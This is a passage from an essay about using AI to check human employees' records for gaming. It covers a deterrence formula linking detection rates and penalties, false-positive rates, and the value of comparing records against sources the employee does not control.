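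Checking has become cheaper too. Gong and colleagues could measure the junk because a language model classified every query. On a sample of 1,000, it agreed closely with the majority of three human readers (kappa 0.815). The company had lowered its target without reading any queries. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles are now better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Many organizations could afford to have an AI read every report, though few could afford to have an expert do it.

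Reading everything changes whether gaming pays. A dishonest employee gains from it, on average, if

benefit > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose faking a set of override reasons secures a $500 bonus. A manager who reads 2 percent of the files and recognises every fake in them detects 2 percent of all fakes, so the penalty has to exceed $25,000 to deter faking. If an AI reads every file but recognises only half the fakes, a penalty of just over $1,000 is enough.

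A system that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest files would result in 100 false accusations for every 10,000 honest files. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not straight to a penalty. ICML's organizers checked every flagged review by hand, even though their test was far less likely to produce a false match.

An AI checker is most useful when it compares the record with something the employee doesn't control, such as a cited source, an access log or the eventual outcome. It could have found in seconds that the West Ham match mentioned in the West Midlands police report never took place. It is much harder to judge from a fluent paragraph whether its author weighed the alternatives, so an organization still has to question the author about that.
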